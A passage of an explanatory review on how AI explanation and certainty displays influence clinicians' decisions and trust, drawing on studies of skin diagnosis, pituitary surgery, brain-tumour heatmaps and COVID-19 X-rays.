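Hiding the AI's prediction after people had seen it did little to change their decisions. When they reconsidered, accuracy changed by 0.2 points among lay people and 2.3 among doctors, and neither change was significant. Designers therefore can't expect a second look to remove the influence of early advice.

Everyone in the experiment made two decisions, so both orders required similar effort. But in a clinic, a doctor who sees the AI's output first would normally decide only once, so recording an independent diagnosis beforehand would take extra time. That might be worthwhile for difficult cases but not for every routine one.

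According to Zewe, the researchers suggested that it might work better to ask people for a diagnosis first and then have the AI point out other conditions to consider. Xu's team found that the AI tended to do better than people when signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when symptoms were atypical. The doctors' three-item lists also improved about twice as much as their first choices, which suggests that many added the AI's diagnosis without giving up their own. The team has not yet tested a display designed to suggest other conditions after a person's first diagnosis.

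## Pituitary surgery: which displays clinicians prefer and which help them

The skin experiments measured how displays changed people's diagnoses. Asking clinicians which display they would like is quicker. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons who remove pituitary tumours in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*.

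Surgeons usually reach the pituitary gland through the nose, guided by a small camera. They open the sella, the bony hollow that holds the gland, close to the carotid arteries that supply the brain. Injuring one of them can be devastating. The AI system in the survey outlines the sella and nearby structures on the camera's picture to help surgeons find their way.

### Five displays on one surgical image

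Every surgeon saw the same still image from an operation, with the AI's outlines drawn on it. The researchers added one of five displays at a time, in random order:

- **Certainty score**: a percentage for each structure, showing how sure the model was of its outline.
- **Certainty map**: dark blue where the model was sure and yellow-green where it was not.
- **Saliency map**: dark blue over the regions that mattered most to the model's answer and green-turquoise over those that mattered less.
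- **Scene similarity score**: a percentage for how closely the image resembled the model's training images.
- **Nearest neighbours**: two similar training images, each with its own similarity score.

The surgeons rated each display on five statements, then ranked the five displays and the outlines alone against each other. The table shows their average ratings out of 5.

| Display | Shows how accurate the AI is | Useful for my goals | Average of all five statements |
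|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | 4.32 | 3.96 | 4.18 |
| Certainty score | 4.38 | 3.85 | 4.08 |
| Scene similarity score | 4.11 | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.64 | 3.49 | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | 3.53 | 3.38 | 3.62 |

Surgeons rated and ranked both certainty displays significantly higher than the other three. They did not rank the saliency map significantly above the outlines alone (p = .071), although a group of this size could have missed a moderate preference for it. Nearest neighbours did no better than the outlines alone (p = 1.000).

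The saliency and certainty maps use similar colours, but only the certainty map shows how sure the model is. One surgeon said that a saliency map shows where the AI is looking but "not whether it's confident about its predictions". Another objected that the saliency map emphasised obvious borders more than the areas between structures, which are the most dangerous in surgery.

A certainty map could help in those areas. A surgeon who sees that the model is unsure about the edge of an artery can check its position with a Doppler probe, which detects blood flow, before drilling.

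Some surgeons nevertheless found the certainty map too cluttered for live surgery and thought it would be more useful for teaching. The certainty score was quicker to read, but it appeared beside the image, so surgeons would have to look away from the operation to see it. Several wanted to combine the two or switch between them.

### How sure is sure enough?

One surgeon asked of the certainty score, "is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?" The answer depends on the harm a mistake would do. Suppose that $p$ is a calibrated probability that a spot is safe to drill, $c$ is the cost of pausing to check and $C$ is the cost of injuring the artery. Drilling without a check is worthwhile only if

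$$(1-p)\,C < c, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{C}.$$

If an injury is 1,000 times as bad as the delay, the surgeon needs a probability above 99.9%. If a mistake elsewhere is only 10 times as bad as the delay, 90% is enough. A single cut-off therefore would not suit every structure.

Another surgeon expected to judge each score against the others on the screen, and would accept 80% if the rest were in the 60s but might not if they were in the 90s. Under the formula, the scores of other structures should not affect that decision.

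The certainty score is also an average over a whole structure, so it can hide low certainty at the edge. If the model's certainty is 99% across four fifths of the sella and 54% in the remaining strip nearest the artery, the score is 90%, whereas the certainty map would show that the strip is less certain.

### Invented percentages and no decisions

Khan and colleagues drew the maps by hand and made up plausible percentages. The complaint that the saliency map emphasised the wrong borders is therefore about a drawing, and a map computed from the model might look different. The percentages were unrelated to how accurate the outlines were, so the rating of 4.38 for showing accuracy reflects how informative the score seemed.

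The surgeons saw only one image and made no decisions with the displays. The survey is good evidence of what they wanted to see, but it doesn't show whether any display would help them reject a wrong outline.

The researchers also acknowledge that surgeons may have been satisfied with displays they misunderstood. Another study, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a test in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood AI explanations.

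### Certainty labels on surgical video

Members of the same group tested certainty labels in *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* (Hudson, Khan and colleagues, 2026). They asked 70 clinicians with experience of pituitary surgery to outline the sella on six video clips, first alone and then with the option of using the AI's outline. Half, chosen at random, saw a basic version. The others also saw labels showing how reliable each outline was, and received both an explanation of the model and earlier publications about it.

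Sixty-four clinicians finished. They saw all but the final clip in order from the AI's best performance to its worst. After each clip, they rated their trust from 1 to 7.

| Clip | Median trust, basic version | Median trust, with labels and explanation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at its best | 5.00 | 5.00 | .521 |
| AI at its worst | 3.67 | 3.00 | .035 |
| Final clip | 4.33 | 3.67 | .019 |

The added information lowered trust when the AI did badly but not when it did well, which is a sign of better-calibrated trust. The labels may not explain the whole effect, because the explanation of the model could also have made people more critical once they saw mistakes.

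The evidence of better performance is weaker. The AI improved people's outlines in both groups, but the groups did not differ significantly on the clips where the AI did best or worst. Hudson and colleagues measured performance with the Dice score, which runs from 0 (no overlap with the correct outline) to 1 (a perfect match). On the clips where the AI did best, senior clinicians scored 0.95 with the added information and 0.90 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .066).

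When the AI was inaccurate, people with the added information scored more consistently. The middle half of their scores spanned 0.07, compared with 0.21 in the other group (p = .004). This measure leaves out the lowest quarter of scores, which would include the outlines most likely to mislead a surgeon.

Certainty displays can also raise trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines on spinal scans. Their average trust was 3.8 out of 5 when they saw the AI's uncertainty and 3.2 when they did not, and they took 39 seconds per review instead of 45. Faster reviews save time if the outlines are good, but they could also mean that physicians check less carefully, and these averages don't show which happened.

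### From simulated operations to real patients

In *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026), 19 neurosurgeons removed simulated tumours with and without the AI, in varying order and at least two weeks apart. Scores for surgical technique averaged 19.8 with the AI and 17.3 without it (p = .027), but the surgeons reported a heavier workload with the AI (p = .014).

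The researchers say the gain depended on experience, with trainees improving and experts staying stable. But the published averages imply that the four experts also gained about 2 points, compared with 2.6 for the 15 trainees. Four people are too few to show whether experts benefit less.

The system included a measure of the model's confidence, which the researchers had refined after an earlier round of simulations. But the experiment compared the whole system with no AI, so we can't tell whether the confidence display contributed. The survey paper cites this group of experiments as a sign that certainty displays may improve operative performance, which is more than this comparison supports.

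Khan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation*, then used a confidence score during real operations. They enrolled eight patients, and the system worked in six. The surgical team could press a foot pedal to display a score such as "Sella: 92%" beside the outline on a second screen. The software averaged the model's probabilities over the area it classified as the sella, then smoothed the result so the number would not flicker.

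The researchers intended this score to show the model's confidence, not to measure the outline's accuracy directly, but surgeons in the survey had rated it the highest of the displays for showing accuracy. A surgeon who reads it that way could be badly misled about the carotid arteries. In a test before the operations, the model marked only about 14% of the arteries' area. The software averages only over the area the model has marked, so the parts of the arteries it misses do not lower the score.

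In the first operation, the model also mislabeled part of a carotid artery as sella. The researchers added training data between operations and saw more accurate outlines in later cases, although the artery outlines remained inconsistent.

The team kept the normal camera view on the main screen and used the AI as a training aid, not to guide decisions. They observed no significant distraction and no complications from the AI. The three surgeons and one nurse who used it reported moderate trust, with a median of 4.3 out of 7. Khan and colleagues leave it to later studies to test whether confidence scores help surgeons rely on the AI at the right times.

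### What 51 studies of clinicians measured

Few researchers have tested the kind of display these surgeons preferred. Of the 51 medical-imaging studies covered by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 37 examined feature attributions, such as heatmaps, and only two examined displays of uncertainty.

The review counted how many studies directly measured each outcome and how many of those reported a positive effect.

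| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies reporting a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Safety, including when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 (33%) |

Higher trust counts as positive here, although it helps only when the AI is reliable. The safety studies come closer to testing over-reliance, and the two with positive results both used designs meant to prompt scrutiny. One showed clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other had them compare similar cases instead of looking at a heatmap, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. These studies had only 10 and 16 participants, so the approach is promising, but it isn't clear how well it would work more widely.

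Two of the other safety studies found harm. In one, clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately when they saw more detailed explanations. One of the remaining two studies found no effect, and the other had mixed results.

Only eight of the 51 studies had a low risk of bias, and one of those eight had 118 participants who were not medical experts. Thirty-three studies (65%) had ten or fewer clinicians. Counting results also gives a tiny study the same weight as a large one and ignores the size of each effect, so 24 positive results out of 33 do not mean that explanations usually raise trust by a useful amount.

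*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a broader review, found a similar gap. Of its 57 studies, 28 reported more trust, confidence or willingness to use AI, while 11 reported a positive change in behaviour. Some of those changes were just greater acceptance of the AI's advice, which is not an improvement when the advice is wrong. Preference can be an equally poor guide to what helps. Kayser's participants ranked written explanations first, although these increased over-reliance the most.

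### A heatmap after the AI's answer

One of the eight studies with a low risk of bias separated the effect of a heatmap from that of the AI's answer. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons and trainees in Canada to read 25 brain scans and decide whether each tumour was a glioblastoma (the most aggressive type) or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, participants gave their own answer, then could change it after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing a heatmap.

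Average accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with the heatmap added. The AI's answer improved accuracy significantly (p = .002), but adding the heatmap did not improve it significantly further (p = .35). The review lists the total rise of 6 points among its positive results for diagnostic decisions, although 5.2 of those points came before the heatmap was added. Explanations therefore did not necessarily improve decisions in all 23 studies that the review counts as positive.

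The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, a method that averages heatmaps from many slightly altered copies of an image. Jin and colleagues chose it from 16 methods because it best reflected how their model reached its answers. But a heatmap that accurately reflects the model can still be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Participants rated how well each heatmap agreed with their own judgement, and the researchers published four examples:

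| AI's answer | Average agreement with the heatmap (0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Right: glioblastoma | 7.3 |
| Right: lower-grade glioma | 3.1 |
| Wrong, on a glioblastoma | 4.1 |
| Wrong, on a lower-grade glioma | 6.7 |

Someone who trusted the AI whenever its heatmap looked sensible would have accepted the last answer and rejected the second. Jin's team think the heatmaps did not help because they gave no reasons and did not describe clinical features that doctors could check. In the review, 31% of the changes people made after seeing an explanation were wrong.

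The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans, so accepting every answer would have given 88% accuracy. To do much better, participants had to recognise its three mistakes. Instead, they changed their answers only when they disagreed with the AI, and their decisions became more like the AI's. The experiment does not show whether a heatmap would have more influence if doctors saw it before they had answered twice.

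### Coloured X-rays in an emergency department

*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) studied a display in everyday use during the first wave of the pandemic. Emergency doctors in San Diego could view chest X-rays that an AI had coloured to show the probability of pneumonia. According to the review of 51 studies, the 45 doctors did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was highly accurate.

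The review classifies these maps as Grad-CAM heatmaps, but if their colours showed the probability of pneumonia, they were more like the certainty maps that pituitary surgeons liked. In that case, the deployment would be evidence that even probability maps may have little effect on diagnoses.

Albert Hsiao, one of the researchers, said in ACEP Now's *Artificial Intelligence Tool Could Help Triage COVID-19 Patients in the Emergency Department* that the doctors still found the system useful in a quarter of their patients. A map can be useful without changing a diagnosis, for example by confirming what a doctor already suspects. The researchers set out to describe doctors' first experiences with the system, so the deployment is weaker evidence about diagnostic accuracy than a controlled experiment would be.

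A smaller study helps explain how a display can affect trust without affecting decisions. For *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Rainey, Bond and colleagues showed X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders to 12 radiographers trained to diagnose from them. The radiographers trusted the AI more when its heatmap matched where they had already found a problem (a correlation of about 0.5). But the researchers recorded only two cases (0.7%) in which someone would have changed their answer because of the AI. If people trust a heatmap because it matches what they have already seen, that trust gives them little reason to correct their own mistakes.
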